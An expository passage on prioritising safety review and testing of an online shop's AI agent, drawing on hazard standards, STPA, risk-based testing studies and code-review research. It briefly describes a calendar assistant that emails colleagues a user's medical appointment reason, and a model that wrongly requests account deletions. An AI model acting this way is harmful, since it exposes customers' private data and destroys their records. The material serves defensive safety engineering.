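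Remedies are ranked too, and that ranking would help the shop at least as much as the levels. The best remedy is to remove the hazard, followed by design changes that make a mishap rarer or milder, protective devices, warnings, and finally procedures and training. A team should avoid relying on procedures and training alone for Critical or Catastrophic hazards. The shop should therefore first ask whether the agent needs a deletion tool at all. An instruction in the prompt to "delete accounts only when the customer is sure" seems closest to a procedure, so it belongs at the bottom of the ranking.

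These categories predate agents built on language models. Hales (2023) reports in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that a 2023 amendment mostly concerned civilian harm in military operations. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that by October 2024 a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and was considering a revision.

### Starting from unsafe actions

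Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) also does without probabilities, but it starts from the commands a system can give. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, and the hazards, meaning states of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. For the shop, one loss is a customer's records and one hazard is that an active customer has no account.
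2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back. The shop's model commands the refund function, the refund function commands Stripe, and an employee can hold up both.
3. List the unsafe control actions. These are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context and under the worst conditions.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about.

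Leveson and Thomas identify four ways for an action to be unsafe, and say that no others exist. In the shop they might look like this:

| The action is unsafe because it is | Refund | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The lamp arrived broken and the customer gets nothing | The shop keeps an account that the law requires it to delete |
| Present | The customer kept a working laptop, or Stripe receives 40 instead of 4000 | The customer only wanted to change an address |
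| Too early, too late or out of order | The customer's bank has already returned the money | The customer still has a parcel on the way |
| Too short or too long | Doesn't apply to a single request | Doesn't apply to one account, but a bulk deletion could run past the end of its list |

The context matters because the command itself is often fine. Deleting an account, for example, is right if the customer has asked for it and a serious error otherwise.

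STPA treats guards more strictly than the military standard does. Under MIL-STD-882E, an employee's approval moves large refunds into a less demanding category, but STPA keeps a mistaken large refund on the list of unsafe actions because the employee might approve it without looking. Every unsafe action links back to one or more losses. If the shop ranks its losses, it can therefore rank the actions too, although it still has to decide how many hours of review to give each one.

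This seems to support concentrating on effect points, where the third step starts, but the fourth step often leads elsewhere. One of the handbook's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the engines on landing. When the legs unfolded, their sensors produced a false signal, which engineers could have expected. The software registered the signal as a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. Nothing had broken, and the shutdown command did what its designers intended. Reading the shutdown code alone would probably not have revealed the problem, which lay in requirements that didn't mention the false signal.

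*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents and analyzes a calendar assistant with three tools, which list events, change events and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues the reason. There is no attacker, and each tool works correctly. As with the shop's order search, the harm comes from combining a read-only tool with an email tool.

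Doshi et al. start by asking what each affected person values, such as privacy for the user and timely notice for the user's colleagues. They derive requirements from the ways these values could be lost, then turn the requirements into rules that software can enforce outside the model. One rule keeps the user's private information out of emails to other people. Another requires an email to every attendee after each change. Tools would need labels for these rules to work, so Doshi et al. propose that the Model Context Protocol require every tool to declare what it can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output.

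They tested the idea with a program that searches a simplified mathematical model for rule violations. The program quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when they were in place. Harmless sequences, such as moving an event and notifying people, still worked under the rules. The result is encouraging, but the search assumed correct labels and covered only sequences of limited length in an abstract model, not a working agent.

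Filling in the tables is tedious. The shop's three effect points require twelve boxes, and an agent with fifty such tools would need two hundred. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool in which ordinary code creates a box for every combination, a language model fills the boxes in, and an engineer judges the answers. This is a sensible division of work, since creating the boxes with code ensures that none are left out.

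STPA's effectiveness is harder to judge. Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons it found every scenario that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. But they promote the method, and they mostly cite workshop presentations as support. Analysts can also apply STPA at a level too general to direct a code review. For example, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies it to advanced AI and derives the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's capabilities. That is a reasonable goal, but a reviewer can't use it to choose which files to read.

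### Grading whole agents

Partnership on AI grades agents, rather than functions, to decide how much real-time monitoring each agent needs. It considers the stakes of an agent's actions, whether those actions are reversible, and the agent's "affordances", such as a lasting memory or the freedom to combine tools. The stakes are high for the shop's agent because it can access personal and financial data.

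A company with thirty agents could use this to decide which one to review first. It is less useful for dividing twelve hours of review among one agent's components, because refunds and deletions both count as irreversible and no dollar figure distinguishes them.

The examples of low and high stakes also overlap. Scheduling counts as low and access to sensitive personal data as high, so the calendar assistant that revealed a medical appointment would be both. A reviewer should presumably use the higher grade, and should check what data an agent can read before relying on a description of its job.

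### Guessed losses, shared parts and neglected code

The model needs only rough estimates, so it is useful even if nobody knows exactly what a wrongful deletion would cost. A reviewer who ignored the formatter and gave six hours each to refunds and deletions would leave an expected loss of $21,500, only about $2,000 more than the best plan. Most of the benefit over an even split comes from recognising that the formatter matters much less than the other two components, which doesn't require a careful estimate.

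Large errors in estimating harm matter more than small ones, and guessing too low is worse than guessing too high. Suppose the reviewer follows the original plan, but a wrongful deletion would really cost $10 million. The plan leaves $105,200 in expected losses, while spending all twelve hours on deletion would leave $65,800. If the deletion would really cost only $100,000, the plan leaves $10,900 and the best plan leaves $6,400. The low guess therefore costs the shop $39,400, and the high guess costs it $4,500. A reviewer unsure which of several figures is right should use their average rather than the most typical figure, because the average accounts for the rare huge loss.

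Nobody will foresee some of the losses. Srikumar argues in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that relying on constraints alone means assuming people can predict failures, and that monitoring is for the failures they can't predict. This is a good reason to keep some money for monitoring. But monitoring doesn't help much when an account with no backup is deleted, because an alert a minute later can't restore it.

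More seriously, the model treats components as independent. The shop's parser reads every tool call, so a defect there could cause wrong refunds and wrong deletions on the same day. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, an aircraft manufacturer had calculated that a lithium-ion battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The system for clearing smoke failed because the battery malfunction shut down the unit that powered it.

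The model can handle part of this if the reviewer lists the shared component separately and assigns it the losses of everything that depends on it. Suppose *k* is 0.2 and the parser has only a 2% chance of a serious defect, but that defect would cost $1.2 million, the sum of the refund and deletion losses. The best plan then gives the parser 3.1 hours, the refund path 2.2 and the deletion path 6.8. The parser gets more time than the refund path even though it is a fifth as likely to have a defect. It is harder to notice which components are shared, such as the login code, which the refund checks use to identify the customer.

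The formatter has a 40% chance of a defect and gets no review. *Tuning for Software Analytics* (2016) warns that any method that concentrates on some parts of the code can hide defects in others. An attacker who learned how the shop divides its review time would start with the formatter, but the model leaves this out because it treats *p* as fixed.

The $1,000 estimate may be wrong too. The formatter is on the path to the email, so a bug that mixed up two replies could send one customer another customer's address. With the other figures unchanged, the formatter is worth some review time once its expected cost passes about $9,500. A one-in-twenty chance that the true cost is $200,000 would be enough, since it raises the average to about $11,000.

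Even then, the best plan gives the formatter only about 14 minutes. That is closer to safety engineering practice than giving it no time. NASA sets fewer and less rigorous requirements for less critical classes of software, and MIL-STD-882E still requires safety testing at level 4. A full hour on the formatter would cost the shop about $1,800 in expected loss on the original estimates, a modest price for checking an assumption that the whole plan depends on. The reviewer should use that hour to find out whether the formatter can ever handle two customers' data at once, and let someone else check for crooked margins.

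## Risk-based testing in industry: what the field studies found

The model above needs probabilities and dollar losses that few companies have. Since at least the 1990s, software companies have made do with rough scores, in a practice called risk-based testing. Like reviewers, testers must choose where to spend limited time, and they have tried this approach on real projects. Their results don't transfer perfectly to review, because testers run software to find out where it fails, while a reviewer may only read it.

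### From a list of functions to a test plan

Großmann, Felderer and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomy to Assess and Tailor Risk-based Testing in Recent Testing Standards*, describe several versions of the procedure. One of them, SmartTesting, works roughly like this:

1. List the items at risk, which are usually the functions of the software.
2. Estimate how likely each item is to contain a defect, often from records of past defects.
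3. Estimate how much damage a defect in it would do.
4. Combine the two estimates, typically by multiplying them.
5. Sort the results into levels, such as low, medium and high.
6. Decide how to test the items at each level.

The risk level can affect what the team tests, how deeply and in what order. In a similar method called PRISMA, a high-risk area might get more test cases, more experienced testers or stricter conditions for declaring testing finished. The international testing standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 makes risk part of test planning, but Großmann and colleagues found that such standards often give little concrete guidance on how to do this.

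### A bank's scoring scheme

Amland (1999), in *Risk Based Testing and Metrics*, published a full example from a project to rebuild a retail bank's software. For each function that ran in overnight batches, the software vendor calculated

exposure = *P* × (*C*<sub>customer</sub> + *C*<sub>vendor</sub>) / 2

where *P* stands for the probability of a fault and each *C* is a cost score from 1 to 3. To get *P*, the team scored four warning signs from 1 (good) to 3 (bad) and gave each a weight. For the function that closes accounts, the scores were:

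| Warning sign | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or changed functionality | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Poor design quality | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Size | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Complexity | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | | | 31 |

The team divided the total by four to get 7.75, then divided that by the highest result for any function to get a *P* of 0.74. (Amland gives the highest result as 7.00, which can't be right, because 7.75 is higher. A value of 10.5, the result for a function that scores 3 on everything, would fit.) A fault would cost the vendor little (1) and the bank a lot (3), so the average cost is 2 and the exposure is 1.48.

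*P* is a ranking score, not a probability. If the highest result is 10.5, even a function with perfect scores gets 0.33. Likelihood can therefore vary by at most a factor of three, as can cost, so the most dangerous function can have at most nine times the exposure of the safest.

That range is too narrow for the online shop. Suppose its reply formatter is new, large, complicated and badly designed, but a fault in it would cost little. Its exposure is 1 × 1 = 1. If the deletion function is old, small, simple and well designed, but a fault in it would cost a lot, its exposure is 0.33 × 3, which is also 1. The scheme ranks the two equally, although deletion's expected loss was 125 times the formatter's in the previous section's invented figures. Cost scores of 1, 10 and 100 would reduce this problem and be closer to the tenfold steps in the US military's severity grades.

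Averaging the two costs can also hide harm to other people. If the team had used the larger of the two cost scores, closing accounts would have had an exposure of 2.22 rather than 1.48. This matters for an agent that can disclose a customer's address, since the customer may suffer much more than the company that built the agent.

### Testing the bank's software

The bank project took about 40 person-years and produced 730,000 lines of code. The vendor had planned to write out every test in advance, but programming ran late and there weren't enough people to do it. The vendor and the bank agreed to test every function to a minimum level and then spend extra time on the riskiest ones.

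For online transactions, the team used a simpler method than the formula. The bank named the 20 transactions it considered most critical, and the team added any in which it had found more than ten faults. A specialist then tested each one until at least an hour had passed without an error. This combination seems good because the bank's list reflected harm and the fault counts corrected the team's early guesses about likelihood.

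Amland reports that the work took fewer hours than originally estimated, but that estimate was for a plan the team never carried out. The new plan also required much less documentation before testing, so some of the saving may have come from writing less rather than from choosing better targets. Amland gives no count of failures after the bank began using the software, so we can't tell from this case whether the extra testing prevented any.

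Some of the extra effort achieved little. The team used a quarter of its online testing resources on automated tests of transactions with more than four functional errors. These tests covered 15% of the transactions and found 2.5% of all faults, partly because they repeated earlier tests after programmers had fixed the known faults. Testers also shared a database and could easily damage one another's test data.

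Amland also compared the 15 transactions with the most faults to the 15 with the fewest. Those in the first group were twice as complex on average, which supports using complexity as a warning sign. But comparing only the extremes makes the relationship look stronger than it would across all the transactions.

### Three companies compared

Felderer and Ramler (2014), in *A multiple case study on risk-based testing in industry*, studied three companies they had worked with, using interviews, documents and data from the companies' own tools.

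One company that makes equipment for testing electrical power systems has software with more than 2.5 million lines of code. A full round of regression tests, which check that changes haven't broken anything, can take three months. The company gives each test a lasting priority based on what customers value, and it treats an inaccurate measurement as worse than a crash, even one that loses data. For each release, testers run all the top-priority tests, then add tests for the code that has changed, with help from a custom tool that records which code each test runs. This lets the company release small fixes without waiting for the full round.

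Another company, which builds telecommunications systems, has a more formal scheme. Software architects score the likelihood of failure, people who work with customer requirements score the impact, and test managers set the weights. Testers must cover every high-risk feature. They test medium-risk features as needed to reach the required coverage, and low-risk features only if time remains.

The scores have less influence on the decision to release the software. *A taxonomy of risk-based testing* (Felderer and Schieferdecker, 2019) lists the risk left in a product among the criteria for ending tests, and the telecommunications company's process manager had wanted to include it in test reports. But the manager who approved releases didn't ask for it and looked at how important each feature was to the customer and how severe its known defects were. Known defects give no information about untested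 features, so a manager could approve a release without noticing that gap.

The remaining case was a nine-month web project with ten people. The team used a list of risks, such as lost connections, to think of tests that the written requirements didn't suggest. However, it gave high priority to tests of a feature's main scenario and low priority to tests of exceptional scenarios, regardless of the specific risks. In the online shop, that rule would give low priority to testing what happens when a customer asks to close an account and then changes their mind, even though this is one of the more likely ways for an account to be deleted by mistake.

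Felderer and Ramler conclude that considering risk makes testing more effective. This is plausible, but they count expected benefits together with achieved ones, and they had no similar projects without risk-based testing to compare against. They acknowledge that they had too little quantitative data for a statistical analysis.

The three companies did not use risk to reduce testing, and often added tests for risks they had overlooked. In a separate study, Felderer and Ramler found that five small and medium-sized companies did use their knowledge of risk to cut the cost and time of testing. Both groups practise "risk-based testing", but dropping tests is safe only if the risk scores are right, whereas adding tests can only increase the chance of finding a serious defect.

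### Experiments on the order of tests

Better comparisons come from experiments that run the same tests in different orders. Many of them use a measure called the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). If there are *n* tests and *m* faults, and the test in position *T*<sub>*i*</sub> is the first to reveal fault *i*, then

APFD = 1 − (*T*<sub>1</sub> + … + *T*<sub>*m*</sub>) / (*n*·*m*) + 1/(2*n*)

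A random order scores about 50% on average, and a better order scores higher.

*Test case prioritization using test case diversification and fault-proneness estimations* (Mahdieh, Mirian-Hosseinabadi and Mahdieh, 2021) uses a related measure, the share of tests that run before one fails. The researchers used past bugs to estimate which code was likely to be faulty, then chose tests that covered this code without being too similar to one another. On 357 versions of five real programs, this worked better than ordering tests by how much code they cover. The bugs were real rather than planted by the researchers, which makes the result more convincing. But the method ranks code only by how likely it is to be faulty and doesn't estimate how much harm a fault would cause.

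Yoon and Choi (2011), in *A test case prioritization based on degree of risk exposure*, did include harm. They ordered tests by risk scores from risk experts rather than from the testers. They tried the method on data from a traffic conflict avoidance system and reported that it detected faults better than an earlier risk-based method.

Hettiarachchi, Do and Choi (2015), in *Risk-based Test Case Prioritization Using a Fuzzy Expert System*, objected that such experiments measure only how fast tests find faults, not whether the faults are in the risky parts of the software. They measured both, on one open-source program and one industrial program. Their method scores each requirement on its complexity, its size, how much it has changed and its potential security threats.

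For the last two scores they used "fuzzy" rules, which let a value belong partly to two categories. On their scale, an 8 out of 10 is 60% "high" and 40% "medium". Rules such as "if both inputs are medium, the result is medium" apply in proportion to how far the inputs belong to each category, and the program combines the results into one number. Tests run in the new order found faults earlier than the alternatives, both overall and in high-risk components. A related study, *A Systematic Requirements and Risks-Based Test Case Prioritization*, also found an improvement over several existing techniques.

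Here is what each study compared and measured:

| Study | Compared with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Amland | The original estimate | Hours of work and faults found in testing |
| Felderer and Ramler | No comparison group | Benefits that staff had seen or expected |
| Mahdieh and colleagues | Orders based on code coverage | How soon a test failed |
| Yoon and Choi | An earlier risk-based order | Fault detection |
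| Hettiarachchi and colleagues | Other orders, including their own earlier one | How soon tests found faults, overall and in high-risk components |

The experiments support the claim that ranking tests can speed up fault detection. They are much weaker evidence that ranking prevents serious failures, because a fault in a high-risk component can be harmless, such as a spelling mistake on the refund page.

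APFD does not weight faults by the harm they cause. Suppose one of the shop's ten tests reveals a crooked margin in the reply and another reveals a wrongful deletion. APFD is 50% if the margin test runs first and the deletion test last, and also if they swap places. But if the shop runs out of time after five tests, it releases the deletion fault under the first order and the margin fault under the second.

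If the shop runs all ten tests before release, it finds both faults in either order, and the better order only gives programmers more time for repairs. Ranking is more likely to prevent harm when a deadline cuts testing short, as happened at the telecommunications company.

### How reliable the scores are

People seem to be reasonably good at judging where defects are. In *Experiences from an Initial Study on Risk Probability Estimation* (Ramler and Felderer, 2013), six members of an industrial project estimated how likely each component was to be defective. They agreed with one another moderately well, and their estimates were significantly accurate when checked against the actual defects.

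That is encouraging, but it covers only likelihood in one project. Harm is probably harder to judge, because a team that sees dozens of defects a year may never have seen a disastrous one. *Practical challenges of requirements prioritization based on risk estimation* (Herrmann and Paech, 2009) describes earlier work in which researchers tried to estimate harm for small companies from national surveys of security losses. The low end of the surveyed losses was a usable estimate of repair costs and lost productivity, but not of damage to a company's reputation or the loss of confidential data, both of which an agent could cause by disclosing private information.

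*Quantifying intra organisational risks* (2014), a study of power-plant engineers and a comparison group of students, found that the labels on a scale changed the probabilities people gave. Two teams could therefore score the same function differently if one team's form used "unlikely" and the other's used "rare".

Herrmann and Paech tested ways to improve risk estimates. In the first experiment, ten students estimated risks alone, and in the second, 24 students did so in seven groups. Results were better in the second experiment, but its participants also had statistics about the risks and clearer definitions, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from group discussion.

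Fuzzy rules can make scores more consistent, but they still depend on the judgement of the experts whose knowledge goes into them. If those experts underestimate a security threat, the program will score it too low every time.

The people who score the risks may also have an interest in the result. At the bank's vendor, the scoring meeting for the batch functions included managers with a deadline to meet and the designers and programmers who had built the functions. They knew the software best, but a low score meant less testing of their own work. Amland reports no manipulation, and the team measured design quality by counting requests for changes, which is harder to bias than an opinion. Still, it seems wise to let someone else score the harm, as the telecommunications company did. For the shop, that might be an employee who answers complaints about missing refunds.

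Safeguards are easy to underrate when they can replace each other. On a one-item order, for example, the shop's price check and Stripe's refund limit can each make up for the other's failure. A reviewer who considers each failure separately would give both safeguards a low score and might test neither, although it could be expensive if both failed. Herrmann and Paech recommend grouping such safeguards and asking what would happen without the whole group.

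Low scores can also appear to confirm themselves, because testers who hardly look at an item will find few defects in it, and next year's scores will use that record. Amland's minimum level of testing and the rule that moved transactions with many faults onto the critical list both help with this. A company could go further and estimate how much its scores miss by picking a few low-scoring items at random and testing them as thoroughly as the high-scoring ones.

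### Testing software that varies from run to run

Risk-based testing carries over most easily to an agent's ordinary code. Given the same order, amount and stored data, the shop's refund function should send the same request every time, so a test that catches the missing conversion from dollars to cents will catch it on every run.

The model may respond differently to the same message, so one successful test is much weaker evidence than it would be for software that always responds the same way. Suppose a customer asks to change an address, and the model wrongly requests a deletion in 2% of such conversations. A single test has a 98% chance of missing the problem. If the runs are independent, testers need 149 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong deletion request.

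For agents, a risk score should help decide how many times to repeat a test, as well as when to run it. The shop might run each deletion test hundreds of times and each formatting test only a few times. If 300 runs produce no wrongful request, the shop can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. If a thousand customers a month ask to change their address, there could still be up to ten wrongful requests a month, so the shop also needs a guard that can block them.

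The experiments on test order are harder to apply to AI agents. Their results depend on a given test revealing the same fault every time, but an agent may fail a test today and pass it tomorrow. To compare two orders fairly, a researcher would have to run each many times.

Choosing tests by what has changed also works less well for the shop's agent. The power-equipment company can select tests by tracing which lines of code have changed. If the shop's provider updates the model, the agent may behave differently everywhere even though the shop's code is the same, and a tool that traces code changes would select no tests. The company's other rule, to run every top-priority test before each release, doesn't have this problem. The shop could run a fixed set of tests for wrongful refunds, deletions and disclosures whenever the model, the prompt or a tool description changes.

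## Where code reviewers look and what they miss

A test plan is fairly easy to enforce, since software can run the tests in the planned order. Review depends much more on where people look. In most software companies, a programmer submits a set of changes called a pull request, and colleagues read the changed files and comment on them before the changes go into the product. If reviewers spend most of their attention on whatever is easiest to inspect, they can let a faulty refund function through even though it was on their screens.

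### Files near the top of the list get more comments

GitHub and similar tools list the changed files alphabetically. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined whether a file's place in the list matters, using 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. The study excluded comments by bots and counted only the first comment in each discussion. Files nearer the top tended to get more comments. The rank correlation between position and number of comments was −0.20, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfectly consistent decline. The link remained after the study accounted for the number of lines changed, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test.

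*Impact of number of files on number of review comments*, a reanalysis on the software data blog Shape of Code, estimates that each file gets about 16% fewer comments than the one before it. At that rate, the fifth file gets half as many as the first. In the online shop, a file called "refund" might come fourth, after "deletion", "email" and "formatter", and would get about 40% fewer comments than the deletion code. If a programmer renamed it "billing", it would come first.

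The pattern also exists in commercial software, but it is weaker. In *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023) mined 51,566 reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a programming tool, and found a correlation of −0.12 in the 9,475 that had comments and more than one changed file. On average, these reviews covered about 15 files, and fewer than two of them received any comment.

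Fewer comments don't necessarily mean more missed bugs, because a reviewer can check a file carefully and have nothing to add. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) followed 756,814 files in 182 projects and checked whether the next pull request to change the same file was a bug fix. It was for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth. The difference is very small by the usual statistical standards (Cohen's *d* was 0.044, and even 0.2 counts as small). Part of it may be due to pull request size rather than file position, since only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file. The researchers also used a rough method to identify bug fixes, looking for words such as "fix" and "error" in programmers' messages.

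Files that later needed a fix had received slightly more comments than the others, perhaps because reviewers comment more on difficult code. A long discussion is therefore not a sign that the code is safe.

### Two planted bugs

Fregnan and colleagues also ran an experiment, because correlations can't show that position itself makes people miss bugs. They asked 106 people, 72 of them software developers, to review five short files. The first and last files each contained a bug, and the researchers swapped those two files for about half of the participants. One bug denied some customers a 10% discount that the documentation promised them. The other doubled the shipping charge for parcels to the UK because one case in a list of countries lacked a "break" statement at the end.

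| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Wrong shipping charge | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The file's position clearly affected whether participants found the discount bug. The gap for the shipping bug could easily be due to chance. Participants had the first file on their screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1.

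Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the gap was larger for the discount bug because a reviewer has to compare the code with its documentation to see that bug, whereas a missing "break" is a familiar pattern. That is plausible, but both gaps are in the same direction, and the experiment was too small to show that they differ in size. If the suggestion is right, it is bad news for the shop, because sending 40 instead of 4000 also looks fine until someone checks Stripe's documentation.

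Shape of Code calculates that first position made a bug easier to find by about as much as three extra years of Java experience did, but that these effects explain almost none of the variation between participants.

### Which security defects got through at Chromium OS

In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021), Paul, Turzo and Bosu compared reviews that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one. The reviews came from Chromium OS, an open-source operating system whose developers review every change. The researchers searched the comments from 404,878 reviews for 105 security-related words and checked the results by hand, which left 516 reviews that had caught a defect. They also traced 239 security defects discovered after review back to 374 changes that reviewers had approved.

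| Type of defect | Caught | Missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 | 100% |
| Failure to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 | 95% |
| Poor coordination of tasks that run at the same time | 109 | 13 | 89% |
| Wrong calculation, such as the size of a buffer | 65 | 17 | 79% |
| Exposing a resource to the wrong party | 15 | 35 | 30% |
| Missing or faulty access control | 8 | 58 | 12% |
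| Missing or faulty check on input | 9 | 72 | 11% |
| Using a resource after its release | 3 | 62 | 5% |

Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch defects visible in a few lines and miss those that require running the code or understanding more of the program. For example, a reviewer can spot a call to a dangerous function from a single line, but to notice an unchecked input, they need to know where the input came from and which code should have checked it.

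This result matters for effect paths because access controls and input checks are often guards in the sense used here. Reviewers caught only about one in nine of the defects in those two rows. A missing guard is probably hard to notice because there is no incorrect line of code to see.

The percentages allow comparisons between types, but they are not catch rates, because the researchers collected the two groups separately. The method also favours some types, because the search words included the names of several dangerous functions and so were bound to turn up comments about them. A dangerous call that nobody exploits may never appear among the reported defects, which would help explain the perfect score. The third row doesn't fit the conclusion well either. Coordination errors often depend on code in several places, yet reviewers caught nearly nine in ten of those collected. Paul and colleagues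 take this as a sign that Chromium OS developers are good at this kind of programming.

They also fitted a statistical model to see which features of a review went with success. Given one successful review and one failure, it rates the successful one higher about 91% of the time. These were its main findings:

- The number of directories that a change touched was the strongest predictor. The more there were, the more likely reviewers were to miss the defect (the odds ratio was 0.76).
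- The odds of catching a defect were 4.55 times as high when the change was a bug fix.
- Reviewers who had done more of a file's earlier reviews did better on it. Those who had done more reviews in general did worse, possibly because they were tired or hurried.
- The number of reviewers made no detectable difference.

Reviews that caught a defect also took longer, possibly because the programmer then had to fix it. The result for directories could partly reflect the size of the change. Changes that touched more directories also tended to touch more files and lines, so the researchers kept only directories in the model.

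The shop's refund path runs through the parser, the three checks, the permission settings and the payment code, which may well be in different directories. A pull request that changes all of them at once is the kind where Chromium OS reviewers missed the most. Splitting it would help only if someone still reads the whole path.

### What reviewers write about

Most comments from human reviewers seem to concern how easy the code will be to maintain. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) reports that in classic studies about 75% of comments were about readability, naming, structure and similar matters. In an influential early count, Mäntylä and Lassenius found that about three quarters of the defects reviewers identified affected maintenance rather than what the program did. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification*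 (2025) cites a later study by Beller and colleagues with the same split.

Security comments are rarer in some projects. Di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli (2016), in *A Security Perspective on Code Review*, found that about 1% of reviewers' comments on the Chromium browser addressed security. At Chromium OS, reviewers were confirmed to have caught a security defect in 516 reviews, or about one in 785, though the keyword search used to find these reviews will have missed some.

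*From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) reports very different figures. In its count, 44.4% of expert reviewers' comments concerned correctness and reliability, 19.2% code quality and 19.1% security. It counted comments that an engineer could act on, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the Chromium figure. But they are a good reason not to assume that reviewers everywhere ignore security.

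Even the 75% figure doesn't show that reviewers look in the wrong places. If a pull request contains nine badly named variables and one refund bug, a reviewer who finds everything will write 90% of their comments about names. They may also spend ten seconds commenting on a name and an hour checking a refund without leaving a comment.

Neither these counts nor the file-position studies measure how much damage a defect could do, and Paul and colleagues didn't compare the severity of the defects that reviewers caught and missed. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that reviewers miss more when a file comes late in the list or when a defect depends on code elsewhere. We don't yet know whether they neglect the code that can do the most harm. A researcher could test this by grading every changed file on its worst possible effect, then measuring how long reviewers spend on files of each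 grade and how many planted bugs they find in them.

### Possible explanations

The evidence is strongest for the effect of file order on reviewers, because Fregnan and colleagues assigned the order at random. The effect is partly due to habit. In a talk for Never Work in Theory, a site about software research, co-author Alberto Bacchelli said his group had recorded how reviewers at a company moved between files. Reviewers started with the first file in more than half of the reviews, and almost 40% of their moves were to the next file in the list.

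*Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) examined real code reviews for signs that reviewers were not going through files in alphabetical order. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, 44.6% of reviewers departed from that order, often to start with the largest changes.

The next best supported explanation is that understanding context takes effort. The types of defect missed at Chromium OS and the result for directories both fit this explanation. Fregnan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Baum and colleagues linked working memory to finding bugs that involve several places in the code, but only weakly to finding other bugs.

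Some reviewers miss a defect because they don't know enough to recognise it, and others because they aren't looking for that kind. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people review a 160-line change with two vulnerabilities and asked them afterwards why they had found or missed each one. One logged a user's email address and unencrypted password after a database error. The other used MD5, an outdated way of scrambling passwords.

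Participants who received no instructions about security most often said they missed the MD5 problem because they lacked knowledge or experience (ten mentions). The most common reason they gave for missing the logged password was that they had been concentrating on something other than security (nine mentions). One wrote, "I was optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security." Three people said that finding the MD5 problem wasn't their job.

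These accounts are useful, but people don't always know why they missed something. In the file-position experiment, 73% of participants said position had no influence on whether they found the discount bug. In Rahman and colleagues' earlier survey of 1,355 developers, however, 64% were worried or unsure about whether the default order made them miss bugs.

There is much less evidence about rewards. The earlier twelve-hour example showed how counting bugs could favour the wrong plan, but its figures were invented. Braz and colleagues mention studies in which developers put easily measured work, such as closing bug tickets, ahead of security, and one in which developers cared more about security than about other reliability problems. Neither finding shows that paying or praising reviewers for the number of bugs they report changes where they look.

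Parkinson's law of triviality is the idea that groups spend the most time on matters everyone understands. It comes from C. Northcote Parkinson's satirical story about a committee that approves a nuclear reactor in minutes and then argues at length about a bicycle shed. The story is only anecdotal evidence about code review. The high share of review comments on naming and structure is consistent with the law, but would also occur if maintenance problems were more common than other problems.

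A checklist full of items that are easy to tick could also misdirect reviewers, though the experiment described next found neither harm nor much benefit from checklists.

### Asking reviewers to look for something else

Braz and colleagues divided their 150 participants into four groups. One group did an ordinary review. The other three heard that the researchers were interested in security, and two of those groups also had to work through a checklist.

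| Instructions | People | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Focus on security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Focus on security, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Focus on security, with a 7-item checklist for this change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The published table gives 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 people is 68%.)

The request alone made a large difference. Braz and colleagues say that it made people "eight times" more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of people who found the MD5 vulnerability roughly tripled. Adding a checklist brought no statistically significant improvement, even when every item applied to the code.

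The logged password is the closest thing to an effect point in these experiments. Most log lines are harmless, but this one disclosed a password to anyone who could read the log, and only one of 33 ordinary reviewers noticed. That reviewer worked at a bank that sent its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs.

More than half of the people who focused on security still missed the logged password. The study also couldn't show whether focusing on security makes people miss ordinary bugs, because the researchers had removed other faults from the code. An experiment by Spadini and colleagues is somewhat reassuring. As Fregnan and colleagues describe it, a review comment that pointed out one bug didn't make people overlook other kinds of bugs, and it reminded them of a kind they didn't usually look for.

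In practice, a company would make the request in every review, and people may stop noticing it after a few weeks. A specific question might hold their attention longer. For example, the shop could ask reviewers "What happens if this sends the wrong amount?" whenever the refund code changes. None of the experiments tested a question about consequences, so this is a guess based on the security result.

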